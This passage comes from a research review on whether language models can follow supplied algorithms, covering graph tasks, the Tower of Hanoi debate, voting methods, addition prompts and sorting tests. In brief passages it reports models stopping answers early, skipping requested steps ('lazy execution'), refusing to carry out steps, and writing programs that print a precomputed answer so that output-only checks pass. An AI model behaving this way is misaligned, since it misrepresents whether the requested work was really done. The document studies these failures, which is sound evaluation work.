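| Coloring | 98.8% | 80.0% | 23.6 | 0.31 | 73% |
| Prim | 93.9% | 41.3% | 15.3 | 1.49 | 21% |
| Borůvka | 92.7% | 21.3% | 20.7 | 1.79 | 16% |
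| Dijkstra | 83.5% | 13.3% | 4.5 | 4.19 | 1% |

On Borůvka's algorithm, Llama chose the right action 93% of the time but completed only 21% of runs, because a complete run generally has no errors. With about 24.5 steps per run, an error rate of 7.3% produces 1.8 errors on average. The corrections column is this same average, the error rate times the number of steps, so it gives no information beyond the step accuracy.

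Complete rollouts were about as common as the constant-error model predicts, or more common, and this was also true of the other language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. So the gap between step accuracy and complete rollouts is not evidence that one error causes another. Podstawski also warns against reading the gap that way, since some decline is expected whenever every step has to be right.

This comparison could hardly have shown such an effect. The models always chose the most likely output, and the prompt depended only on the graph and the current state. Until the first mistake, a free rollout therefore uses the same prompts as the test with correct states and should get the same answers. The answers to the correct states already determine whether a run will be free of mistakes. The free rollout adds information only after a mistake, such as whether the final answer is still right.

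In breadth-first search, Qwen got 97.0% of steps right. At a constant error rate, it would have completed 46% of graphs, but it completed 95.3%, or all but seven. The corrected runs needed about 115 replacements, and if nearly all of them were in those seven graphs, Qwen made an average of about 16 mistakes on each. The mistakes were clustered even though the program restored the correct state after every one and never showed Qwen its earlier answers, so these seven graphs must have been difficult for Qwen in some other way.

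Llama's failed Dijkstra runs still got most distances right, although they first went wrong after only four or five steps. Across all its Dijkstra runs, 86% of the distances in the final answers were correct. Complete runs have every distance right, so the failed runs must have averaged about 84%. For Prim and Borůvka, some answers marked as failures may have been correct. Edge weights were whole numbers from 1 to 10, so a graph can have several minimum spanning trees, but only one matched the reference answer.

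### Fine-tuned and instruction-only models

All the scores above come from fine-tuned models. Podstawski trained a separate version of each model for each algorithm, on about 22,000 examples of a state followed by the correct action. Without fine-tuning, the two models completed none of 1,800 runs. They again completed none of 1,800 when asked to write a short rationale first.

These two sets of results measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The fine-tuning results show that training on examples can teach a very small model to carry out breadth-first search. The fine-tuned models did not need to follow instructions in the prompt, because training had adjusted their weights to suit the algorithm.

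The prompt for the instruction-only models specified only how to write an action, so their zero does not show whether they can follow a supplied algorithm. The prompt gave no worked examples, and Podstawski does not describe it as explaining the algorithm's rules. A model could know breadth-first search and still list neighbors in a different order from the reference program. Podstawski notes that the models sometimes chose correct actions, so malformed output was not the only problem. Testing whether they can follow a supplied procedure would require putting the full procedure in the prompt, including how to break ties.

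### A new mistake or an old one?

Errors can also cluster because some steps are hard, whatever happened before them. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested this on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of pieces in a row swap places. They put the optimal strategy in the prompt and asked for each move separately, from a correct position. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves, but they were wrong more than half the time on a few moves in the larger puzzles. The hard moves differed between models.

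They also had the models write eight moves in a row. When GPT-5.2 got the first move right, it tended to get the following ones right too. Pushkin and Abbé interpret this to mean that a correct start steadies the model. They may be right, but a correct first move is also more likely in an easy part of the puzzle, where the following moves are probably easier too. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing which histories contain mistakes.

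Planting a single error shows whether a model carries it forward. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a list of records and number each one, with reasoning switched off. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of its numbers, at around step 100, to 10 more than the true count. Sixteen to 20 steps later, the count was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs, as the model had kept adding 1 correctly. When a reminder of the true count came before every record, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

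A single reminder worked less well. Serval made the counter fail by inserting irrelevant text before each record, then stated the true count once, right after the first error. Of the 15 runs with an error, eight returned to the true count for at least five steps, but four of those later went wrong again. In five others, the reminder had no visible effect. Schweim and Ahmad (2026) found in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that how well a model recovers is only partly correlated with how long it stays correct, so the two may be separate abilities.

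Accuracy can fall late in a run even when the model has made no earlier mistakes. Serval's model also had to flag records it had already seen. Among steps with no earlier errors, it got 3 of 2,682 wrong before step 200 and 5 of 385 afterwards. A second machine gave similar figures. Self-conditioning can't account for this rise, but five errors is very few, and the later part of the run included repeats of records from up to 300 steps earlier, which are harder to recognise.

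*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) classifies errors in ordinary runs without planting any. The model they test, gpt-oss-120b, calculates MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 128-bit code, through 196 calls to small programs. The programs do the arithmetic, and the model has to pass four numbers correctly from each round to the next. Pai and Xian find the first wrong number in a failed run and put it into a correct implementation of MD5, which finishes the calculation. If the resulting code matches the model's, the model most likely made one mistake and carried it to the end. If not, something else went wrong later.

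On the main provider, 34 of 105 runs produced a code and 21 of those codes were correct, so 20% of all runs succeeded. The success rate also fell sharply when the model's reasoning from earlier turns was removed. Removing earlier turns had helped Gemma 3 with the running sum, where the model needs only the last total. Hiding the history can remove useful working along with the mistakes, so it isn't a clean test of self-conditioning.

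Researchers could improve the test by planting wrong totals in turns 1 to 98 of the edited histories but leaving the total in turn 99 correct. The right answer in turn 100 would then be the same whether they calculated it from the previous total or the true one. The model would have no wrong total to carry forward from turn 99, so if its accuracy still fell as the number of planted mistakes rose, seeing those mistakes would be the likely cause.

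## The Tower of Hanoi with its solution in the prompt

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of *N* disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The largest disk can't move until all the others are on the spare peg, so the solution has three parts:

1. Move the top *N* − 1 disks to the spare peg.
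2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the *N* − 1 disks from the spare peg onto the largest disk.

Parts 1 and 3 are smaller versions of the same puzzle, so the player can solve them in the same way, down to a single disk. A procedure that uses itself like this is recursive. If *T*(*N*) is the number of moves for *N* disks, then *T*(*N*) = 2*T*(*N* − 1) + 1, which gives

*T*(*N*) = 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1.

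The shortest solution takes 7 moves for three disks, 255 for 8, 1,023 for 10 and 4,095 for 12. Disk 1 is the smallest, and three disks move from peg 0 to peg 2 in this order: disk 1 to peg 2, disk 2 to peg 1, disk 1 to peg 1, disk 3 to peg 2, disk 1 to peg 0, disk 2 to peg 2, disk 1 to peg 2.

### Apple's experiment

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models and ordinary models from the same families on this puzzle and three others. They mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, but also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The prompt contained the rules, the three-disk solution as an example and an instruction to list every move. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at each number of disks.

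A program carries out the listed moves and checks each one. The attempt fails if the model tries to move a disk that isn't on top of its peg, puts a disk on a smaller one, or ends the list before the whole stack is on the third peg. Extra moves aren't penalized, and a model can pass by any method that works, so the score doesn't measure whether the model followed the algorithm in the prompt.

The reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, and with more disks their accuracy fell to nearly zero. They wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but shorter ones near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though most of the models had plenty of tokens left.

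Shojaee and colleagues then added pseudocode for the recursive solution to the prompt and used the original prompt as the control. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at roughly the same number of disks. This surprised them because finding a solution should take far more computation than carrying one out. They concluded that reasoning models have trouble following logical steps.

A simpler explanation for the Hanoi result is that the models had already learned the solution, since the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses. If so, both prompts tested execution, and the pseudocode added no new information. The prompt also made using the pseudocode optional, with the words "You can use this algorithm as a scratchpad". With 25 attempts, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

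Shojaee and colleagues use a second puzzle, Checker Jumping, to answer the point about familiarity. It has *N* red checkers on the left of a row, *N* blue ones on the right and one empty space between them. A checker can slide forward into the space or jump over one checker of the other color. Swapping the two groups takes (*N* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves. Models probably know this puzzle less well, so an algorithm should help more. Putting one in the prompt made no meaningful difference here either, and the models' accuracy collapsed even earlier, at about four checkers of each color, or 24 moves.

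However, the algorithm in that prompt is a search, not a list of steps to the solution. It tries each legal move in turn and goes back when it reaches a dead end. It also depends on a function, TryMove, that the pseudocode never defines. With two checkers of each color, searching in the listed order takes 14 forward moves, six of them on dead-end branches, to find the 8-move solution. Following the procedure step by step is therefore more work than writing out the answer, and it requires keeping track of where to return after each dead end.

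Pushkin and Abbé's prompt for Checker Jumping gives a much more direct rule than Apple's search procedure. It describes the positions from which no solution is possible, and any legal move that avoids them belongs to a shortest solution. Apple's result on this puzzle shows that a search procedure didn't help, which is weaker than showing that models can't follow explicit steps.

### Too many moves to write?

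The best-known reply came within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argues that the collapse mostly reflects the experiment's design. Lawsen is the only listed author, but according to a note, Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, contributed enough to be first author, which the preprint server's policies don't allow.

The first objection is that the answers are too long for the models' token limit. Lawsen estimates 10 tokens per move, so a list of moves for 8 disks needs about 2,550 tokens, one for 12 disks about 41,000 and one for 13 disks about 82,000. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the longest list that fits is the one for 12 disks. An earlier draft assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step, which would have put the limit at 6 or 7 disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected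 the calculation, which put the limit well above the point of collapse.

Lawsen then argued instead that models cut their answers short although they have room for more. In one replication, posted on Twitter, a model wrote part of a Hanoi solution and added "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Under Apple's scoring, that answer fails even if every move in it is correct.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that models fail within the token limit and usually make their first wrong move long before the end. With 8 disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. Even 12 may be too many, because the prompt tells models to include the complete list of moves in both their reasoning and their answer, which would take about 82,000 tokens. But that problem doesn't arise with 8 disks, and stopping early wouldn't make an earlier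 move illegal.

The second objection concerns the scoring. When one wrong move fails the whole attempt, even a very accurate model will fail most long puzzles. The constant-error model shows how large this effect is:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% accuracy per move | Success at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
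| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve most 8-disk puzzles but hardly any 12-disk ones, even though its accuracy per move is the same. A drop in the share of solved puzzles is therefore no evidence that the model's reasoning has broken down.

Shojaee and colleagues tested part of this objection by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0, without random sampling. The model collapsed at 8 disks, whereas with normal sampling it still solved 18.2% of 8-disk puzzles and collapsed at 9. But temperature 0 doesn't remove the errors a model makes when its most probable token is wrong, and these add up in the same way as sampling errors.

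The samples are also small. Hanoi has only one starting position for each number of disks, so repeated attempts at temperature 0 should be nearly identical and count as little more than one trial. The 18.2% can't be a share of 25 attempts, but it matches 4 out of 22. The researchers kept only attempts in the requested format, so they may have dropped a few.

### Errors that come too early

The length of the solution can't explain every failure, because some errors came too early. Shojaee and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got through more than 100 moves with 10. If a model got 99.9% of moves right, only about 5% of its runs would contain an error in the first 50 moves, and its typical first error with 12 disks would come around move 680.

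For half of all runs to fail by move 50, Claude's accuracy per move would have to be about 98.6%. That rate would also explain the collapse at 8 disks, since Claude would then solve the puzzle 3% of the time. But it would solve the puzzle only 65% of the time with 5 disks, where it was nearly perfect. Its accuracy per move must therefore have been higher on small puzzles than on large ones.

The individual moves don't get harder, though. To move 12 disks to peg 2, the player first moves the top 11 to peg 1, which requires first moving the top 10 to peg 2. The first 1,023 moves of the 12-disk solution are therefore the complete 10-disk solution. A model that follows the recursive procedure for 100 moves with 10 disks has already produced the first 100 moves for 12. If it then fails before move 50 with 12 disks, the cause is probably how it approaches the larger puzzle.

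One possible explanation is shorter reasoning, since models wrote less of it for puzzles beyond their limit. Lawsen also notes that, on large puzzles, models skip the intermediate positions and go straight to the final list. Such a model has no written record of where the disks are. The evidence is thin, however, because elsewhere in the paper Shojaee and colleagues say only that models "sometimes" fail earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

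Raju and Netrapalli kept the number of disks at 10 and varied the length of the answer by asking for only the first *c* moves. They also shuffled the disk labels so that a model couldn't recite a memorized solution. Their prompt supplied a rule for choosing the disk at move *n*: write *n* in binary, find the last 1 and move the corresponding disk. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary, and the last 1 is third from the right, so disk 3 moves at move 12. Any disk except the smallest has only one legal destination.

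Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew. The rule requires no planning and the number of disks never changes, so a longer answer is enough to cause a collapse. The shuffled labels add a lookup to every move, which makes the task harder than Apple's in one respect.

### Writing a program instead

Lawsen's third objection is that models can give the solution in a shorter form than a full list of moves. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" and answers of under 5,000 tokens, but gives no success rates and says the budget didn't allow enough trials for strong statistics.

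Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so reproducing one is little evidence that a model can carry out the steps. They compare letting a model answer with a program to letting students use software in an exam on integration.

Both sides can be right. A correct program suggests that the model knows the recursive solution, but to list the moves correctly, the model must apply that solution hundreds of times. Apple's version with the algorithm already gives the solution in the prompt, so evidence that models know it can't explain why they fail. Lawsen's result fits the view that execution is the problem, and Shojaee and colleagues interpret their own experiment the same way. They disagree about whether the models are unable to write the list or merely don't write it.

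A reasoning model asked to write a program that solves a problem may instead solve the problem first and then write the answer into the code. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, looked for this in 2,000 responses from three reasoning models to problems involving scheduling, logic grids and stacking blocks. The models had instructions to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of responses their reasoning contained attempts to solve the problem.

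Most of this effort was redundant, since the programs usually worked out the answer again. About 9% of the programs that ran copied some or all of the answer from the reasoning. In 47 cases the program printed an answer it had not computed. Of those that the researchers could check, all 26 with a correct answer passed and all 19 with a wrong answer failed. Checking only the output can't distinguish the 26 from programs that solve the problem.

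Lawsen's models almost certainly didn't write out the moves before writing their Hanoi programs, because a full list for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens and the models used fewer than 5,000. They may still have recalled a textbook program instead of working one out.

Amonkar and colleagues also tested a remedy in the scheduling problems, replacing names, times and places with placeholders and giving the program the real values only when it ran. Tokens used for solving the problem fell by 97%, and accuracy didn't fall. A similar precaution for Hanoi would be to ask for a function that accepts any number of disks and then run it with several different numbers. To detect recall, researchers could change a rule, for example by forbidding direct moves between the two outer pegs. The textbook program would then make illegal moves, and a correct solution would need 3<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 moves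 instead of 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1.

### One piece at a time

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether long answers were the only obstacle by breaking the puzzle into pieces. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves, put the resulting position into a new prompt and asked for the next moves. They used 3 to 10 disks, and Gemini still failed consistently from about 8. They conclude that the length of the output was only part of the problem.

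The conclusion is reasonable, but the test doesn't fully remove the effect of length. Each answer is short, but a full solution for 8 disks needs at least 255 correct moves. At 99% accuracy per move, only 8% of runs would succeed. With ten trials at each size, that success rate would often produce no successes.

Starting from the middle also changes the task. The researchers adapted Apple's standard prompts, which contain the rules but no algorithm, and the recursive solution starts from a full stack. Suppose disk 3 is on peg 0, disk 2 on peg 1 and disk 1 on peg 2. The model has to reason that disk 3 must go to peg 2, so the smaller disks must first be on peg 1. Disk 2 is already there, so disk 1 moves to peg 1. With 8 disks, this reasoning can take eight steps, and the model has to repeat it for every new prompt.

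In a second version, two copies of Gemini took turns and saw each other's moves. They did worse and began to struggle at 4 disks. Most of their moves were legal, but they often moved disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution. Checking only for illegal moves would not have caught this failure.

In the same study, Gemini also wrote long, correct lists of moves for River Crossing. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Lawsen had pointed out that Apple's puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat have no solution, and Apple's researchers have since dropped them. With a four-person boat, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs, which took up to 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat, although that solution is much shorter.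 A four-person boat probably allows a simple pattern that the model can repeat, so the difficulty of a list depends on more than its length.

Pushkin and Abbé compared long and short answers more directly, with the optimal strategy in every prompt. They tested o4-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The models wrote the complete solution in one response, wrote as many moves as they could before restarting from the position they had reached, or wrote only one move per request. With each move, the models had to give the resulting position. Each single-move request contained the rules, the strategy and the current position, but no history.

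Single moves generally worked best on both Hanoi and Checker Jumping, though GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on the larger puzzles. Self-conditioning can't affect single moves, because the requests don't include the model's earlier answers. But if the model makes a mistake, the wrong position goes into the next request, and nothing in the method corrects it.

Pushkin and Abbé ran o4-mini 25 times at each position in Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, and it was wrong at most twice (8%) at any one position. The model can therefore nearly always apply the strategy to a given position, so failing a whole puzzle doesn't mean it has failed to understand the rule. But 25 attempts are too few to distinguish 99% accuracy at a position from 99.9%, and that difference decides whether a long run succeeds.

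Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer reduces errors when they are independent. With three attempts, an error rate of 8% falls to less than 2%, and more attempts reduce it further. Pushkin and Abbé describe a 2025 system by Meyerson and colleagues that combined single moves with voting to complete a million-step Hanoi task without an error. So a language model can carry out very long Hanoi solutions, provided that an external program splits up the work, tracks the position and counts the votes.

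Voting works less well on Checker Jumping, which has a few hard positions where a model may give the same wrong answer nearly every time. In most of its errors there, o4-mini chose the right move but wrote out the new position incorrectly, typically dropping an R from a long row of Rs. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra B. Pushkin and Abbé think that numbering the checkers might prevent these errors, but they didn't test it. On Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, o4-mini's errors came mainly from choosing the wrong move. A model's difficulty with a puzzle can thus come partly from the puzzle's notation.

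Their own method, called LEAD, works as follows:

1. Ask for the next move several times, each time in isolation. If all the answers agree, accept the move.
2. If they disagree, ask for eight moves in a row, starting from the current position and also from the one before it.
3. Take the current move from each of these sequences as a vote, and continue until one answer leads by three votes.

The idea behind LEAD is that a model may get a hard move right when it reaches that move from an easier one. With 12 checkers of each color, o4-mini never solved the puzzle with isolated moves. It succeeded in 16% of runs with voting and in 56% with LEAD. With 13 of each color, LEAD succeeded in 76% of runs, using about 7 million tokens per solution, or about 36,000 for each of the 195 moves.

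### Models in 2026

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles, among them Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Across the puzzles, the models did well on small versions, but their performance fell sharply, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that depended on the puzzle. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

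Utsho and colleagues propose that a model that really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually as the puzzle grows, while one that relies on familiar patterns should collapse abruptly. This test doesn't work for Hanoi, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that followed the algorithm with 99.9% accuracy on each move would solve 77% of puzzles with 8 disks but only 2% with 12, which looks abrupt on a graph of accuracy against disks. Their paper gives the formula that predicts this. Plotting accuracy against the number of moves, or keeping the number of disks fixed as Raju and Netrapalli did, would make the two cases easier to tell apart.

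These puzzle results date from April 2026 or earlier, so they don't cover the strongest current models. The closest evidence for those models is the October 2026 test by Chen and colleagues, in which even GPT-5.6 Sol was less accurate on longer runs of ordinary programs.

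## Addition and sorting: how the wording of an algorithm changes the result

Apple's pseudocode made no measurable difference on the Tower of Hanoi, but three years earlier a written procedure had greatly improved a model's addition. Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, gave Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, three example sums and tested it on sums with answers of up to 19 digits. Codex got 9.5% of the 19-digit sums right when the examples showed only questions and answers, and 90.5% when they spelled out every step, although no example had an answer longer than five digits. Spelling out every step in this way is the algorithmic prompting that Zhou and Sedghi later described. Codex is long out of date, so the percentages matter less than the comparisons between prompts.

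### Six prompts for one sum

Here is how the main prompts treat 128 + 367:

| Prompt | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Few-shot | The sum and its answer, 495 |
| Chain of thought | 128 + 300 + 67 = 428 + 67 = 495 |
| Instructions only | The rule in words and letters, with no worked sum: add from right to left and carry 1 when a column exceeds 9 |
| Scratchpad | After the first column: 1 2 + 3 6 remain, the answer so far is 5, the carry is 1 |
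| Detailed scratchpad | The same, plus 8 + 7 + 0 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1 |
| Algorithmic | Explanations in words, the remaining digits of both numbers, 8 + 7 + 0 = 15, the last digit of 15 is 5, and (15 − 5) / 10 = 1, so the next carry is 1 |

The instructions-only prompt is the most similar to the loan rule because it states a correct procedure without a worked example. Codex's accuracy with this prompt fell as the sums got longer, but a fuller description of the same method raised it above 90%. Someone who had tried only the instructions-only prompt might have concluded that Codex couldn't do long addition.

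The plain scratchpad did extremely poorly. Zhou and colleagues think it leaves the carry rule too ambiguous, and they give 182 + 376 as an example. Adding the columns from right to left gives carries of 0, 1 and 0. The correct rule is to carry 1 when the total reaches 10, but "carry 1 when one digit is even and the other odd" also fits all three columns. The scratchpad did considerably better when it showed where each digit and carry came from.

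Smaller changes also lowered accuracy, such as leaving the equation for the carry out of the algorithmic prompt or making the model pick out digits by position. In the final prompt, the model copies the remaining digits at every step and always takes the last one, so it doesn't have to look up a position. Copying then became the main source of error. Codex never added a column wrongly, but in more than half of its wrong answers it had miscopied the second number's remaining digits.

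The algorithmic prompt is also much longer than the others, and the length alone could have helped. Zhou and colleagues tested this by adding examples to a few-shot prompt for addition and subtraction until it used as many tokens as the algorithmic one, but accuracy didn't improve.

A detailed procedure can also interfere with other parts of a task. In 50 math word problems with large numbers, one copy of the model worked out what to add and passed each sum to a second copy that had the algorithmic prompt. The share of correct additions rose from 61.9% to 98.4%, and overall accuracy doubled to 55.8%. But the share of problems set up correctly fell from 70.6% to 57.7%, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the special markers the first copy had to write around each sum.

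### Changing the names

A program gives the same results whatever its functions are called, as long as the names are consistent. To test whether this also holds for Codex, Zhou and colleagues first removed most of the English from the algorithmic prompt. In the new version, Len(FN)=3 meant that the first number had three digits, and MaxLen was the larger of the two numbers' lengths. Accuracy fell slightly.

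They then renamed Len and Max. Accuracy fell further with the meaningless names VBZ and UXO, and it dropped significantly with Str and Min, which mean other things in programming. The paper shows the size of these drops only as curves on a graph.

All three versions work through the same sums with the same numbers, so a reference executor would treat them identically. If Codex had learned what each name meant only from the examples, it would have done equally well with all three. It did worse with VBZ than with Len, which suggests that a familiar name helps the model interpret a step. Comparing VBZ with Str tests whether a familiar name can also do harm, because neither name helps the model. Rare strings may be harder to process, which could explain some of the trouble with VBZ, but Str and Min are common in code. Their effect most likely arose because Codex used the meanings it had learned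 in training.

Only sums of numbers with different lengths can reveal this mistake. On 9980 + 29, a model that takes "Min" literally would number the columns from 2 instead of 4, and would run out of column numbers with two digits left to add. On 128 + 367, the mistake would have no effect because both numbers have three digits.

Ordinary rules can contain the same trap by accident. Suppose the bank defined "income" as what remains after rent. The applicant's ratio would then be 1,520 / 3,100 = 0.49, and the reference answer would be "reject". A model that used the everyday meaning of income would still get 0.38 and approve her, with no error in its arithmetic.

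### Planting errors in the examples

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether Codex was following the steps or only copying their format. They changed one digit in the examples' calculations but kept the totals, so that a line read 8 + 6 + 0 = 15 instead of 8 + 7 + 0 = 15. Accuracy fell slightly when a minority of steps contained this error and dropped to nearly zero when every step did. They conclude that the model follows the algorithm as the prompt presents it, whereas in earlier experiments wrong answers in few-shot examples hardly mattered.

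The result shows that the content of the steps affected the answers. It is less clear whether Codex followed the altered steps, because they don't form a usable procedure. A model could imitate them by writing a digit that is too low, then either give the right total anyway or add up what it had written. Accuracy near zero could therefore come from confusion.

A consistent change would be more informative. If every example started with a carry of 1 instead of 0, the procedure would give 496 for 128 + 367. An answer of 496 would indicate that the model followed the prompt, while 495 would indicate that it used ordinary addition instead.

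### Prompts that force execution

The 26 algorithms on which GPT-4 scored 100% came in carefully engineered prompts. Zheng and colleagues used several devices to make the model carry out each step:

- The model had to number every line of its working.
- The prompt already contained the first step of the working, so that the model would continue it instead of paraphrasing the instructions.
- Where an algorithm compares two values, the prompt could ask for their difference first and then for its sign.
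- The prompt gave the position of each item in a list and replaced fixed variables with their values, such as "i < 4" for "i < n".
- It banned "Repeat", "Continue" and "...", which models use to skip steps.

When Zheng and colleagues replaced the instructions with Python code for the same algorithms, GPT-4's average fell to 65.4%. It still got every case right on bubble sort, insertion sort and quicksort, but only half on heapsort. Of the older models, GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from six correct answers in ten to ten on bubble sort with Python, while Text-Davinci-003 fell from seven to none. These figures are rough, with only ten cases per algorithm, but wording that helps one model can clearly hurt another. The Python version changes both the language and the amount of detail, so the comparison can't show which of the devices mattered.

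The devices also change what the test measures, some more than others. Numbered lines do not change the procedure. Filling in values and positions removes lookups, and in the running-sum experiments models did much worse when they had to look up numbers while adding. The subtraction replaces one step with two. A reference executor gives the same answer either way, since *v* > *w* exactly when *v* − *w* > 0, but the model now has to write down a number before it decides, whereas before it could guess.

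In the loan rule, the second line would become "subtract 0.40 from the ratio, write down the result, and reject if it is positive". This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can execute a procedure that a person has broken into small steps, but a bank that wants to know whether a model will follow its policy as written needs to test the original line. GPT-4 scored 100% on the first kind of test, and the score with Python shows that results on the second kind can differ.

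### Sorted lists without the sorting

Another problem with sorting as a test is that every correct method produces the same list. Insertion sort and bubble sort both turn 4, 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 4, so the final answer can't show which one the model used, or whether it used either. But the intermediate lists differ. The first pass of bubble sort gives 3, 2, 1, 4, while the first insertion of insertion sort gives 3, 4, 2, 1. Zheng and colleagues checked GPT-4's intermediate lists for bubble sort and found them all correct in all ten cases.

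In *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the code of eight sorting routines and lists of 10 to 40 numbers. The model was accurate on the longest lists but wrote considerably less text for them than for shorter ones, so it probably skipped the algorithm's steps. La Malfa and colleagues call this lazy execution. Accuracy also depended more on how well known the algorithm was than on how much work it required. On long lists with repeated numbers, models often left out some of the repeats, a mistake that correct swapping could not produce.

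Zheng and colleagues consider memorization unlikely in their own test. The inputs were random, and a model relying on memory should have done well with Python code for textbook algorithms, which is easy to find online. This is a good argument against memorized answers but a weaker one against a remembered method, because a model that knows how to sort can sort a list it has never seen.

*AlgBench* (2026) has an error category for this kind of substitution, which applies even when the model's solution is correct. It covers models that use a formula or try every possibility instead of applying the requested algorithm, as well as models that refuse to carry out the steps. Raju and Netrapalli tried to prevent substitution by leaving the word "addition" out of their digit-by-digit procedure for adding two numbers, to discourage models from using a method they already know.

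### Rules that contradict the familiar ones

Researchers can detect recall more directly by altering a well-known algorithm so that it gives a different answer. La Malfa and colleagues paired five classic routines with slight variants and removed the telltale function names:

| Classic routine | Variant |
|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | Padovan numbers |
| Bubble sort, ascending | Bubble sort, descending |
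| Sum of the first *n* numbers | Add the even ones, subtract the odd ones |
| Is *n* prime? | Is *n* + 1 prime? |
| Sum of a Collatz sequence | Sum of its even numbers only |

Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two, while each Padovan number is the sum of the numbers two and three places back. The Fibonacci sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and the Padovan sequence begins 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3. Across 50 simulations of each routine, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B were accurate on classic routines such as Fibonacci and significantly less accurate on variants such as Padovan. Explicitly telling the models to simulate the code step by step helped only marginally.

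The models may have done worse on the variants because they recognized the classic routine and gave its answer, or because they were poor at executing code all along and recall hid this on the classic versions. Counting how many wrong answers match the classic routine's output would help distinguish these explanations. Some variants also need slightly more work, such as checking whether each Collatz number is even. Descending bubble sort is the fairest test because it takes the same steps with one comparison reversed.

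*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed the meaning of the symbols. Each prompt contains the complete rules of a small programming language and a program written in it, and the model has to give the variables' final values. In one version the rules swap familiar operators, so that + means subtract and < means greater than. In another, symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script replace the usual ones. The swapped operators correspond to Str and Min in the addition prompts, and the unfamiliar script corresponds to VBZ and UXO.

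Two swaps can cancel out. Suppose the supplied rules make + mean subtraction and < mean "greater than", and a program sets *x* = 7 + 2 and then checks whether *x* < 8. Under these rules *x* is 5, and the check is false because 5 is not greater than 8. Under the ordinary rules *x* is 9, and the check is also false. A model that ignored both swaps would therefore get the check right, while one that applied only one of them would get it wrong. Asking for the value of *x* as well distinguishes a model that ignored both swaps from one that applied both.

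Across 11 models, accuracy reached 90% with ordinary meanings. It fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the meanings were swapped and the programs became more complex. That range reflects both changes, so the swap alone may have caused a smaller drop. The typical program grew from 19 lines in the set written by people to 794 in a computer-generated set.

The two versions also differ in length. Swapping operators leaves the number of tokens unchanged, but the unfamiliar script lengthened the median human-written program from 81 tokens to 142. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) improves on this design by using new symbols that are each one token long. Its models have to decide whether a program runs or breaks a rule and, if it breaks one, name the rule.

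In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), the prompt tells the model to add before multiplying, so 2 × 3 + 4 is 14 instead of the usual 10. But 1 × 3 + 4 is 7 in either order, so a test set with many such expressions would overstate how well a model follows the rule.

### Words outside the rule

Text that isn't part of any procedure can also affect which method a model uses. Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Invisible Lottery*, had models write code for 11 tasks that each have several correct solutions. Over 46,535 runs, they varied incidental parts of the prompt and recorded which algorithm the model chose. When a prompt stressed readability, 89% of the programs for visiting every node of a tree used recursion, compared with none when it stressed saving memory.

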